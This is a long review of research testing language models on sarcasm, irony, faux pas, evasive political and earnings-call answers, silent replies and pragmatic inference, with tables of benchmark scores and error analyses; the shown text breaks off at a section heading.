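Researchers have tested language models on sarcasm with two kinds of material, and the results seem to conflict. Psychologists use short stories that end in an ironic remark, and GPT-4 outscored people on one such test in 2023. Computer scientists use large collections of social-media posts and lines of dialogue, each labelled sarcastic or not. On those, capable models still got roughly three items in ten wrong in 2025, and small classifiers trained to detect sarcasm sometimes did better.

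### Irony and faux pas

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) psychological tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. They gave each test to each model in 15 separate chats and to about 50 people. They ran the GPT models in April 2023, and all three models are now obsolete.

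The irony test has 12 stories, each in two versions, one ending in an ironic remark and the other in a sincere one. The respondent judges whether the speaker believed what they said, so a model can't do well by calling every remark ironic. GPT-4 scored higher than people, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04). GPT-3.5 recognised every sincere remark but missed some ironic ones, and Llama 2 misjudged remarks of both kinds. The irony items were the only ones in the set that weren't publicly available, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised them.

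GPT-4 did much worse on faux pas, which are remarks that hurt someone because the speaker doesn't know, or has forgotten, a relevant fact. As with sarcasm, the reader has to reason about what the speaker knows, but here the speaker means the remark literally. In one of the 15 stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 scored well below people, and GPT-3.5 scored close to zero. Llama 2, otherwise the weakest of the three models, gave the expected answer every time in all but one of its runs.

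Both GPT models correctly identified that Jill would feel hurt. When they went wrong, they nearly always answered that the story didn't say whether Lisa knew. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: the models might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, might generate the right explanation without ranking it above the others, or might rank it as the likeliest but not commit to it. To distinguish between these, the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every item right.

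A model that always assumed ignorance would also get full marks on this test, because "didn't know" is the right answer every time. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories, each with three possible endings. In one, Michael goes to a school reunion and meets Amanda, a former classmate. At school he was an awkward boy who wrote poetry. Amanda may complain to him about an awkward poet she hopes to avoid, which implies that she hasn't recognised him. She may ask whether he still writes poetry, which implies that she has. Or she may ask where the bar is, which implies nothing either way. A new group of 900 people answered one item each, and each model answered every item 15 times.

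GPT-4's answers changed with what the remarks implied, as people's did. Llama 2 did not distinguish between neutral remarks and ones implying that the speaker knew, so its near-perfect faux pas score probably came from a bias towards answering that the speaker didn't know. GPT-4 was still more cautious than people. After neutral remarks like the one about the bar, it declined to choose in 47% of its answers, compared with 9% for people. Declining is arguably the better answer there, since the remark gives no evidence of whether the speaker knew. But GPT-4 also declined in 19% of its answers when the remark implied that the speaker knew, while none of the 298 human answers did.

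Strachan and colleagues attribute this caution to training that discourages models from making things up. That is plausible, though they could not inspect OpenAI's training. Their experiment does show that GPT-4 could draw the inference, and that a marker who treats "the story doesn't say" as a failure to understand will underrate a cautious model. The same may be true of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which in Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' test often refused to endorse beliefs that a speaker had only suggested.

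Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 in November 2023, telling it to give the single most likely answer and to put itself in the characters' shoes. It scored 92% on a version of the faux pas test, compared with 95% for adults in an earlier study. The instruction probably helped, but this version also awards marks for saying who made the remark and how the listener felt, which GPT-4 had done well before. Up to 42% of its answers still contained a word such as "maybe". Another of their tests includes two stories that involve irony. With German prompts, GPT-4 got full marks on both in all ten runs. With English prompts, it got full marks on the more elaborate story but only about half marks on the simpler one, where it hedged in all ten answers.

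### A children's test of metaphor and sarcasm

Yakura (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability Using a Psychiatric Screening Tool*, came to the opposite conclusion about sarcasm. Researchers designed the tool to help identify children with what was then called Asperger syndrome, who often understood metaphors but not sarcasm. It has ten short scenarios, five testing metaphor and five testing sarcasm, each with five possible answers. The table gives the number of correct answers out of five.

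| Model or group | Metaphor | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly 2.0, 12 billion parameters | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 1 |
| 199 children aged 8 to 10 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

Larger models did better on metaphor but not on sarcasm, where no model got more than the one correct answer expected from guessing. On one sarcasm question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both chose "lovely", presumably the literal reading. Yakura suggests that people learn sarcasm through emotional learning, which text alone may not provide, and that models might need a different kind of training data. Another suggestion is that training models to avoid bias may also discourage them from guessing at people's subjective judgements. Strachan and colleagues found similar caution, but caution can't explain the choice of "lovely", because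 choosing it means committing to a wrong reading.

Five questions are very few, but a model as good as the children would get one or none right only about once in twenty attempts, so GPT-4's score is unlikely to be bad luck. The form of the question may matter more. Strachan and colleagues asked directly whether the speaker believed the remark, which invites the reader to consider that they didn't, while a choice among five answers may not prompt that thought.

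Newer models rarely fail on stories like these. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several of them on the Strange Stories, a 1994 set about lies, jokes, sarcasm and similar speech. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Anthropic's Claude with thinking switched off got full marks on sarcasm. Claude with thinking and Grok-3-mini lost some marks on the same story. Judging by the scores, there were only about three sarcasm stories. Models may have met them in training, although Strachan and colleagues had found that no model did better on the published Strange Stories than on new ones with the same pattern. Gemini-3.5-Flash's near-perfect score on the PragMega irony items is better evidence because it comes from more items.

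In the story that Claude and Grok misread, a boy is cleaning the kitchen for his father when he opens a cabinet and a bag of flour falls out and bursts. The father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Both models considered sarcasm but rejected it because the father might have looked only at the clean part of the room. That seems unlikely, but the story doesn't specify that he saw the flour.

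### Who decides that a post is sarcastic

In the collections of posts and dialogue, each item has only a label, with no story to explain the remark. Labelling methods differ widely between collections. The table describes six collections.

| Collection | Material | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh | Tweets | The author's hashtag, such as #sarcasm |
| SemEval 2018 Task 3 | Tweets | Hashtags, then a check by annotators |
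| Riloff | Tweets, hashtags removed | Outside annotators |
| iSarcasmEval | Short texts | The authors themselves |
| Sarc7 | Television dialogue | Four trained annotators |
| ContentBench | Invented posts about research | Three language models that had to agree |

*SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the first four. Labelling by hashtag takes little work, but people are most likely to add #sarcasm when the text might mislead readers without it, so removing the tag can leave a post that nobody could classify. The untagged tweets may include sarcasm that their writers didn't mark. Zhang and colleagues discarded 7,804 noisy tweets from the original 51,189 in the Ghosh collection.

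Outside annotators can record only the sarcasm that a stranger recognises. This favours exaggeration and obvious clashes of tone, the cues that a model can most easily learn. A joke that only the writer's friends would understand is labelled sincere. iSarcasmEval has the most trustworthy labels because people labelled their own posts, but readers may have no way to tell what the writer meant. Television writers want viewers to follow the joke, but they can rely on an actor's voice and face, which a transcript leaves out.

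### Language models against trained classifiers

Zhang and colleagues compared eleven language models with older, smaller ones trained on labelled examples from each collection. They report F1, a score that combines the share of posts a model calls sarcastic that really are with the share of sarcastic posts it finds. GPT-4 Turbo, the best language model, averaged 64.5 with no examples in the prompt and 67.5 with two. RoBERTa, one of the trained classifiers, averaged about 72.5. Zhang and colleagues concluded that language models still performed worse than trained classifiers on sarcasm.

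Their tables support this less firmly than it sounds, because the F1 scores seem to be calculated differently for the two kinds of model. The clearest case is iSarcasmEval, where the figures imply that 38 of the 299 test posts are sarcastic. With two examples, GPT-4 scored 52.3, which is its F1 for the sarcastic posts alone. RoBERTa's 63.5 is probably an average over sarcastic and sincere posts. If it covered only the 38 sarcastic posts, RoBERTa's stated precision and recall would imply an accuracy of about 91%, but the table gives 78.9%. GPT-4 would score about 70 on the same average. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. By that measure, GPT-4 with two examples was three points ahead of RoBERTa on one collection of online debates, six behind on another, and level on iSarcasmEval.

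On iSarcasmEval, GPT-4 found 34 of the 38 sarcastic posts but labelled 92 posts sarcastic in all, so most of those labels were wrong. Llama 3 8B labelled nearly every post sarcastic. These errors are the opposite of a literal bias and resemble the 2024 result in *PUB*, where Llama 2 misread sincere figures of speech as sarcastic. The people who wrote the posts also labelled them, so some of the posts the models got wrong may look sarcastic to human readers too.

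Results have improved since then, but not dramatically. The next table gives the F1 scores, averaged over both classes, that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *RAM-SD*. Their system, also called RAM-SD, is built on GPT-4o. It looks up six similar labelled examples, chooses a method of analysis and combines the outputs of several specialised prompts.

| Collection | GPT-4o alone | Trained RoBERTa | RAM-SD |
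|---|---|---|---|
| Online debates, first version | 70.1 | 69.9 | 74.5 |
| Online debates, second version | 72.0 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Television dialogue | 65.8 | 66.0 | 69.3 |
| SemEval tweets | 63.2 | 69.1 | 87.1 |

RAM-SD's average of 77.7 is the best of these results, but the size of its advantage depends on the collection. Without the labelled examples, its score falls from 87.1 to 80.9 on the tweets but doesn't change on television dialogue, so some of the gain on the tweets probably comes from learning how that collection's annotators use the label. Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, found less to gain from elaborate systems. When they simply asked GPT-4.1-mini for a verdict, it averaged 73.0 on the two debate collections and the tweets, slightly above the 71.3 of BERT, another trained classifier. Their own system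 reached 75.0. They also ran a rival system, CAF-I, with GPT-4.1-mini, and it averaged only 64 on the same three collections, compared with about 77 in Zhou and colleagues' table.

### Seven kinds of sarcasm

*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task. Models were given 690 lines of television dialogue, together with the lines before them, and had to classify each as not sarcastic or as one of seven kinds of sarcasm: self-deprecating, brooding, deadpan, polite, obnoxious, raging or manic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning had the best accuracy, 57%. Always answering "not sarcastic" would have scored about 50%, because about half of the lines aren't sarcastic. Gemini 2.5 had the best F1 averaged over all the categories, 0.37, compared with 0.67 for a fifth annotator who labelled the same lines.

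People also found some kinds of line hard to label. The fifth annotator agreed with the original labels on 95% of the sincere lines and 87% of the self-deprecating ones, but on only 39% of the brooding ones. Claude agreed on 91%, 26% and 6% respectively. Its gap on self-deprecation is the most informative, because people clearly agreed on how to label those lines.

A model could understand what a speaker means and still fail this test, because the categories describe the manner of the sarcasm. Gao and colleagues define brooding sarcasm as frustration hidden behind politeness, and polite sarcasm as insincere compliments or excessive courtesy. An employee who says they would love to stay late again could be using either kind, and either way the boss should understand that they don't want to stay.

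Gao and colleagues think the models relied on surface features such as flat wording and contrast. In their example, Howard tells Raj over a video call that Bernadette has just taken the dog for a walk. Raj asks whether they went down Liars' Lane, then explains that liars go there, "Like you, you big liar!" Every model classified this as obnoxious sarcasm. The annotators correctly labelled it sincere, because Raj really thinks Howard is lying, even though the insult and exaggeration are typical of sarcasm.

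### What the reader has to know

Inoshita and Mizuno's definition of sarcasm helps to explain why stories are easier than posts. For a text u, let M(u) be the evaluation that the words express, from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). Let C(u) be the situation in which someone says it, and E(C(u)) the evaluation that most people would expect in that situation. The text is sarcastic if the two have different signs:

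sgn M(u) ≠ sgn E(C(u))

In the kitchen story, the text gives the reader both a positive M ("everything is so clean") and a negative E (flour all over the room). In a single post, C is missing. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, give the example of "Yeah, right.", which can express agreement or scorn. Inoshita and Mizuno's system has a model invent a likely situation, including who is speaking to whom and what has just happened. Other tests leave the model to guess the situation. In *Small Wins Big* (2026), for instance, the model is given one sentence in a mixture of Hindi and English and must reply with a label and no explanation. If the model imagines a different situation from the one the writer of the post was in, it can reason well and still get the wrong answer.

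A clash between positive and negative isn't enough to make a remark sarcastic, as Inoshita and Mizuno acknowledge, because jokes, exaggeration and lies can produce one too. In one of Holl-Etten and colleagues' stories, Michael thinks that his friend Amanda's marriage won't last, but tells her at the wedding, "I'm sure you'll be very happy together." His words are positive and his expectations negative, but he is telling a white lie. He wants Amanda to believe him, whereas a sarcastic speaker wants the listener to realise that the remark isn't sincere. A reader can tell the difference only by knowing what Michael wants Amanda to think, which the story makes fairly clear.

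If missing facts are the main difficulty, models should do well on posts that state the facts. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested this, though with a different aim. Its benchmark, ContentBench, consists of 1,000 invented posts about academic papers, including sarcastic ones that praise a weak result extravagantly. One post praises the robustness of a finding that disappears if the researchers leave out participant 12. Only 12 of 59 inexpensive models recognised the sarcasm, and the rest classified it as genuine praise. But the best models identified nearly all such posts. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick identified all 500 posts in a set that Haman had selected because GPT-3.5 Turbo got them wrong. GPT-5 Mini identified 99% of them, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters identified 4%.

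Haman kept a post only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label, and he checked every label himself. These scores therefore measure agreement with stronger models on clear cases. A model couldn't do well by calling all praise sarcastic, because a separate part of the test includes 100 posts of genuine praise, and the three tested models did nearly as well there. To understand the post about participant 12, a reader has to know that a result based on one person is worthless, and no single word in the post indicates this.

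Television dialogue fits this explanation less well. The models in Zhou and colleagues' comparison could read the preceding lines, yet GPT-4o did no better on this dialogue than on isolated debate posts. However, earlier lines of dialogue differ from a narrator's statement of the facts, and Gao and colleagues suspect that brooding, deadpan and polite sarcasm also depend on tone and on the relationship between the speakers.

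### Models of late 2026

No published test appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026 on either kind of material. The claim that models fail at sarcasm in short stories was already out of date before those models appeared, because GPT-5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash make almost no mistakes on such stories. Later models are unlikely to be worse. Surface cues can still mislead models, at least when a picture supplies the situation. In *PragMatch*, Qwen3-VL often called a sincere caption sarcastic when researchers planted a word such as "ironic".

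The question is open for isolated posts. The scores of about 65 to 75 come from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, which are well behind current models, and were compared with the scores of trained classifiers instead of people. Haman cites earlier work in which human annotators were also unreliable on sarcasm, so a score of 75 may be close to what a careful reader could achieve.

A better test would use posts whose writers have said whether they were being sarcastic. Several people and a current model would judge each post, first alone and then with the surrounding conversation. If the model's errors fell on the posts that people disagreed about, and the conversation helped it as much as it helped them, the low scores would reflect missing information. If the model misjudged posts that all the people understood, that would show a failure to recognise sarcasm.

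## Tests of evasive and silent replies

To understand a deflection, a listener has to notice that the question went unanswered and then infer why. When Leslie asks about a man and Jane praises the latte, Leslie has to recognize that Jane hasn't answered and then guess that Jane would rather not discuss him. A listener can notice the deflection without working out the reason for it.

Recognising an evasion takes some inference, because many replies that seem to change the subject, such as "I have an exam tomorrow" after a dinner invitation, are indirect answers. The listener has to look for an implied answer and fail to find one. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) separates indirect answers, which imply the missing information, from replies that only look like answers. Some speakers deliberately blur this distinction. A radio host asked whether Bill Clinton is guilty of treason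 might reply that he himself has never said so, but many people have, hinting at a yes that he can later deny.

People also misjudge whether a question has been answered. Intagliata reports in *Candidates Tend to Not Dodge Questions* that two thirds of the accusations of dodging in 14 US presidential debates had no merit. Some of these accusations came from rival candidates, who stood to gain from them, so ordinary listeners may judge better.

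Explaining an evasion depends on knowing what the speaker has at stake, because the wording of the reply may not reveal the motive. Clayman (2001), in *Answers and Evasions*, points out that journalists favour hostile questions, and that a straight answer can damage a politician's policies, career or reputation. Evasion can also hurt a politician. When Bob Dole gave an equivocal reply in 1996 about whether tobacco is addictive, his opponent's campaign attacked him and he got weeks of bad press.

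Most recent work tests only whether models notice that a reply is evasive. It uses large collections of replies by politicians and company executives, and models must judge whether and how each reply falls short of an answer.

### Nine labels for a politician's reply

*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes CLARITY, a task in the yearly SemEval language-processing competitions. Systems classify answers from interviews with US presidents, using data and labels from *I Never Said That* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024). The dataset has 3,448 question-and-answer pairs for training, 308 for development and 237 for the final ranking. Most date from 2006 to 2023, but the final set goes back at least to 1953. Interviewers often ask several things at once, so the organisers split the questions and had annotators judge the reply to each part separately.

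Each reply has one of nine fine labels, each belonging to one of three coarse labels. The table paraphrases the label definitions from the prompts in Tan and Thien (2026), *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*. It also gives the number of development replies with each label and the F1 score of the paper's best system, the model Grok-4-Fast with reasoning switched on.

| Coarse label | Fine label | What the speaker does | Replies | F1 |
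|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | Gives the requested information directly | 91 | 0.73 |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Gives an answer that the listener must infer | 60 | 0.31 |
| Ambivalent | General | Keeps to the topic but offers only vague remarks | 52 | 0.32 |
| Ambivalent | Partial | Answers only part of the question | 6 | 0.13 |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Acknowledges the topic, then goes off on a tangent | 21 | 0.31 |
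| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question and talks about something else | 54 | 0.30 |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | Openly refuses to answer | 12 | 0.72 |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | Professes not to know | 8 | 0.82 |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks a question back | 4 | 1.00 |

"Deflection" is much narrower here than in ordinary use. It covers replies in which a president takes up the topic and then attacks an opponent or praises his own record. Jane's remark about the latte would count as dodging, because she drops the subject altogether. A president who responds to a question about a meeting between Putin and Kim Jong Un by talking about China's economy would also be dodging.

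The coarse labels don't separate answered questions from unanswered ones. "I wore gloves" would be an implicit answer, which is labeled ambivalent, just like a complete change of subject. About a quarter of the ambivalent replies in the training data are implicit answers, so a system can do well on the coarse labels without being able to tell whether the speaker answered. None of the nine labels indicates a motive, so "Whose role?" counts as a non-reply whether the speaker is stalling or confused.

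### Agreement and scores

Three annotators labelled each of the 308 development replies. All three chose the same fine label for 41% of the replies, two agreed on 49%, and each chose a different label for 11%. Their overall agreement was 0.47, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They most often disagreed over whether a reply was general or implicit, explicit or implicit, or a deflection or a dodge. Agreement on the coarse labels was higher, but still only 0.65 for distinguishing clear from ambivalent replies.

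The competition used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The winning team, TeleAI, scored 0.89 on the coarse labels and 0.68 on the fine ones. The runners-up scored 0.85 and 0.61, and the median on the fine labels was about 0.52. TeleAI first separated the three kinds of open non-reply from everything else, then rechecked the ones it was unsure of, and then sorted the other replies into the six remaining labels. It derived its coarse labels from the fine ones.

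Thomas and colleagues originally reported a baseline of 0.68 on both the coarse and fine labels, which would mean that no team beat it on the fine ones. Tan and Thien report revised baselines of 0.82 for the coarse labels and 0.57 for the fine ones. TeleAI clearly beats both, but only six of the 41 ranked entries beat the coarse baseline and seven of 33 beat the fine one.

Much of the gap between 0.89 and 0.68 arises because the fine labels are nested within the coarse ones. Mistaking a dodge for a deflection is an error on the fine labels but not on the coarse ones, since both are ambivalent. The fine labels are scored leniently. According to the task's website, SemEval's *CLARITY*, a system is right if it matches any of the three annotators, which would give it two or three acceptable labels on more than half of the development replies.

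Thomas and colleagues describe a persistent gap between human understanding of evasion and the systems' performance. The human level is hard to determine, though, because their annotators disagreed with one another. A fourth annotator, scored the same way, might not do much better than 0.68.

### Taking a relevant reply for an answer

Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, examined the mistakes of a small classifier they had trained for the task. In one misclassified exchange, from February 2016, a reporter asked the president whether he would consider a recess appointment, which bypasses a Senate vote, if his nominee didn't get a hearing. He replied that there was plenty of time to follow the normal process, and added, "I expect them to hold hearings. I expect there to be a vote." The reply sounds confident and stays close to the topic, and the classifier labelled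 it clear, but the president never says whether he would consider the appointment.

The classifier also mislabelled some very short replies. It called "Whose role?" ambivalent when it was a clear non-reply to a question about someone's role in Syria. Syed and Pedersen suspect that such replies contain too few words for the model to use. The classifier also labelled some clear short answers ambivalent, such as the president's reply "You left off two zeros" when a reporter asked in 1953 whether he had described something as a "billion dollar steal".

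This classifier has only 184 million parameters and isn't a chat model, so its mistakes alone are weak evidence about larger systems. But Tan and Thien found a similar weakness in Grok-4-Fast, which labeled 42% of the implicit replies as explicit. They conclude that it often treated a relevant reply as a direct one.

Grok-4-Fast also found answers in replies that the annotators had labelled as dodging. It recognised only ten of these 54 replies as dodges. Going by Tan and Thien's percentages, it labelled 14 of the others implicit, 12 general and 11 deflections. In one case, an interviewer asked whether a Republican leader owed somebody an apology. The president mentioned a "difference of attitude", then defended the PATRIOT Act, an anti-terrorism law, at length. The model labelled the reply a deflection on the grounds that he had acknowledged the topic, but the annotators thought he had abandoned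 the question. Tan and Thien argue that step-by-step reasoning leads the model to read too much into vague political language. This resembles the over-reading in *DRInQ*.

Some of these mistakes are debatable. An interviewer asked a president, "Would you campaign against Senator Joe Lieberman on Iraq?", and he said, "I'm going to stay out of Connecticut." Lieberman represented Connecticut, so the reply means no. Grok-4-Fast and one annotator labelled the reply implicit, but the other two annotators labelled it dodging, so the model's answer counted as wrong. The model seems to have made an inference that the majority missed.

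Apart from explicit replies, the model did well only on the three kinds of open non-reply, with F1 scores between 0.72 and 1.00, though there were only 24 of these. Speakers who refuse to answer or say they don't know usually do so in recognisable words, while those who dodge the question give no such signal. The surface-cue explanation predicts this pattern, but the annotators, too, disagreed most about the replies without a signal.

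Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, give a reason to think that some errors came from the labelling scheme, because GPT-5's original prompt did not make clear where the annotators drew the lines between labels. GPT-5's score on the coarse labels rose from 0.64 to 0.72 after they revised the prompt, mainly by adding descriptions of the fine labels under each coarse one. A combination of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and an open Qwen model scored 0.80 on the coarse labels and 0.59 on the fine ones. Showing models everything the interviewer had asked, rather than only the part under examination, raised their scores by nearly five points on average but lowered those of small trained classifiers.

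### Executives on earnings calls

On earnings calls, company executives discuss results and take questions from financial analysts. *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) takes questions and answers from transcripts of these calls and sorts the replies into three groups. A direct reply answers the question, an intermediate reply gives related information but sidesteps the point, and a fully evasive reply ignores or refuses the question. Ma and colleagues first tried five levels, but the annotators disagreed too often.

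The test has 1,000 replies, about a third in each group. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 100.

| Model | Direct | Intermediate | Fully evasive | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva-4B | 82.2 | 80.1 | 92.4 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.6 | 78.3 | 91.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.4 | 79.3 | 91.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 91.2 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.4 | 64.3 | 75.0 | 66.9 |

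Ma and colleagues trained Eva-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 84,000 replies labelled by language models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did most of the labelling, and GPT-5.2 helped settle disagreements, so it isn't surprising that Eva-4B scores about as well as they do. Fully evasive replies are the easiest for every model to identify. They include refusals in which the speaker nearly says outright that they are avoiding the question, such as an executive's reply that they "probably can't give you too much of a sneak preview" of new products.

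The human labels are based on less annotation than those for the politicians. One person labelled the 1,000 replies, and a second person labelled 100 of them and agreed on 89. Ten of the 11 disagreements involved the intermediate label. The sample of 100 is too small to reliably distinguish the best models' accuracy of about 85% from the 89% agreement between the two people.

Eva-4B got 152 replies wrong. In about half of these, it labeled a direct reply intermediate, typically because the executive had hedged. When an analyst asked whether something was still expected to occur, the executive answered, "We do expect it to occur soon." The model apparently reacted to "expect" and "soon", although the executive had plainly said yes. It made the opposite mistake on questions that asked for a number, where it tended to label a reply direct if the executive listed specific actions but gave no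 figure. Evasive replies often do contain hedging words, and direct replies often contain specific detail, so both mistakes are consistent with the model relying on surface cues.

Five or six of the top models also failed on about a third of these 152 replies, and only about a tenth were missed by Eva-4B alone. Ma and colleagues take the shared errors as a sign that the replies are ambiguous. But models trained on similar text may also rely on the same cues, and a single annotator's mistakes would make every model look wrong. Having several people label the roughly 50 shared errors would help separate these explanations. If they disagreed with each other, that would suggest the replies are ambiguous, and if they all chose the original label, that would suggest the models share a weakness.

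The models also differ in how strict they are. On 3,645 training-data replies that the two main labelling models had labelled differently, Claude Opus 4.5 chose "direct" 53% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose "intermediate" 57% of the time. The line between a hedged answer and a partial evasion is partly a matter of convention, so a model whose threshold differed from the annotator's would score lower even if it understood every reply.

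### Replies without words

A silent reply makes the noticing easy, since anyone can see that the other person hasn't answered. What remains is to work out what the silence means. Eo and Lim (2026), in *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, built a test of this from 50 everyday situations, some of them drawn from GPT-4o's output. In each, one person says something and the other responds in one of four ways: with silence, written as "...", with an emoji, with a gesture described in brackets, or with an indirect remark. In one situation, A asks B to help with a house move at the weekend. In the spoken version, B says, "Oh, my legs hurt." The silent version offers five interpretations:

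- Correct: B is turning down the request by deliberately staying silent.
- Misinterpretation: B is agreeing through silence.
- Literal: B has nothing to say and didn't respond.
- Similar wording: A wants help with moving, which is the act of relocating.
- Abstract: A is asking a question and B isn't responding to it.

Eo and Lim compared 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, with six students. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20. The table shows, for some of the models, accuracy on the spoken replies and average accuracy over the three kinds of wordless reply.

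| Model or group | Spoken replies | Wordless replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| o3 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Six students | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Most of the models, including some very small ones, scored about 0.9 on the spoken replies. They averaged 0.45 on silence, 0.51 on emoji and 0.67 on gestures. People scored 0.91 on silence. With 150 items, the differences among o3, Qwen and Llama 70B are too small to rank them.

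Eo and Lim analysed the errors of GPT-4o, Llama 70B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. For each kind of reply, more than half of the errors were choices of the abstract option, which correctly states that B isn't responding but leaves out what the lack of response means. Only 11% to 23% were misinterpretations, such as taking a refusal for agreement.

The instructions asked for the option that best captured the "underlying intent", so the abstract option is still wrong. But the reason for choosing it may be caution, as it was when GPT-4 declined to commit itself on the faux pas stories. A silent reply, written as three dots, gives a listener less evidence of what the speaker means than an excuse about sore legs.

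Worked examples helped the larger models. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained most, o3 in particular, and the 70-billion-parameter model improved steadily as Eo and Lim added examples. Models with 14 billion parameters barely improved, and the smallest got slightly worse. The examples may have taught the larger models how to read silence, or only that an answer should give a motive, not a description. Ruis and colleagues' worked examples mostly taught the answer format. If Eo and Lim's did too, the models could already explain many of the silences without them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of most models, and GPT-4o's fell by more than 0.3.

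Using three dots for silence may be a flaw in the test, because the dots can also mark cut text or a message that failed to arrive. Eo and Lim told the models to assume that both people were engaging faithfully in the conversation, and all four models they tested without this instruction did worse. The answer options also mention silence, which makes a missing message a less likely reading. Still, the literal option, that B had nothing to say, fairly describes an empty message. Replacing the dots with "(says nothing)" would remove the doubt and match the format of the gestures. That format may partly explain the higher scores on gestures, since "(Points to the broken laptop.)" puts the excuse into words.

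The human baseline is also small, with six students from American, Korean, Vietnamese and Bangladeshi backgrounds and 50 silent replies. The small sample can't explain a gap of 0.46, but it leaves the exact human score uncertain. The students' agreement was 0.79, so they mostly chose the same option, but they had read that the silence was part of a good-faith conversation and were choosing from a list of possible meanings.

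In ordinary conversation, silence can mean several things, and Eo and Lim list refusal, avoidance and tacit agreement. If someone asks "Am I disturbing you?" and gets no reply, the answer is probably yes. After "You don't mind if I open the window?", silence more likely means permission. Its meaning also depends on the relationship and perhaps the culture, and the test is only in English. For some exchanges, a careful stranger may be unable to conclude more than "B isn't responding".

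## Experiments on thinking time and training

Examples with written-out reasoning raised GPT-4's score on situation-triggered replies in 2023, but asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered most models' scores on silent replies. Both comparisons changed the prompt as well as the amount of reasoning. Many newer models have a thinking setting, so researchers can now vary the reasoning while keeping the model and test items the same.

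### One model with thinking on and off

In *Entertain, then Cancel* (October 2026), a large-scale study, Kou and colleagues varied how much each model thought without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and recorded how it interpreted words such as "some" and "or". In a typical item, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the question is whether the speaker thinks that not every boy plays. A "yes" answer takes the remark non-literally, and a "no" answer takes it literally.

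Both readings are permissible, so Kou and colleagues marked neither as wrong. They measured the share of non-literal readings, R:

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Here n is the number of items, and rᵢ is the share of the model's answers to item i that take the non-literal reading. The effect of thinking is R with full thinking minus R with thinking off. With full thinking, the model reasons until it stops on its own or reaches 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). For Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, the prompt with thinking off differs only by an empty block where the reasoning would go.

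The table gives the effect for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The first three rows show changes in R and the rest show changes in accuracy.

| Inference | Change with full thinking (points) |
|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all" | −28.2 |
| "Or" implying "not both" | −36.4 |
| "Good" implying "not excellent", and similar pairs | +5.5 |
| Indirect answers in the Circa collection | +17.5 |
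| Indirect answers in Ruis and colleagues' test | +6.5 |
| Metaphors | +10.7 |
| Presuppositions | +22.2 |

Without thinking, the model read "some" as "not all" about 30% of the time and "or" as "not both" about 37% of the time. With full thinking, both rates fell to about 1%. This test had only about 30 items per word, but on a larger set of 300 per word, both readings fell by 37.7 points. The gain on Ruis and colleagues' items is small enough to be chance, but the gain on Circa is not. In one Circa item, someone considering a new job is asked whether they want a new challenge and replies that they have been bored at work.

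So thinking weakened two textbook conventional inferences and helped with replies whose meaning depends on the situation. This complicates the claim that models are reliable on conventional inferences and fail on situation-dependent ones, because changing a setting can make the same model look better at either kind. The losses were concentrated in words that have a strict definition in logic, so the split doesn't quite match the one in the claim. The inference from "good" to "not excellent" is also a scalar implicature, but the model drew it slightly more often with thinking, though still only about 10% of the time.

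### Cutting the reasoning short

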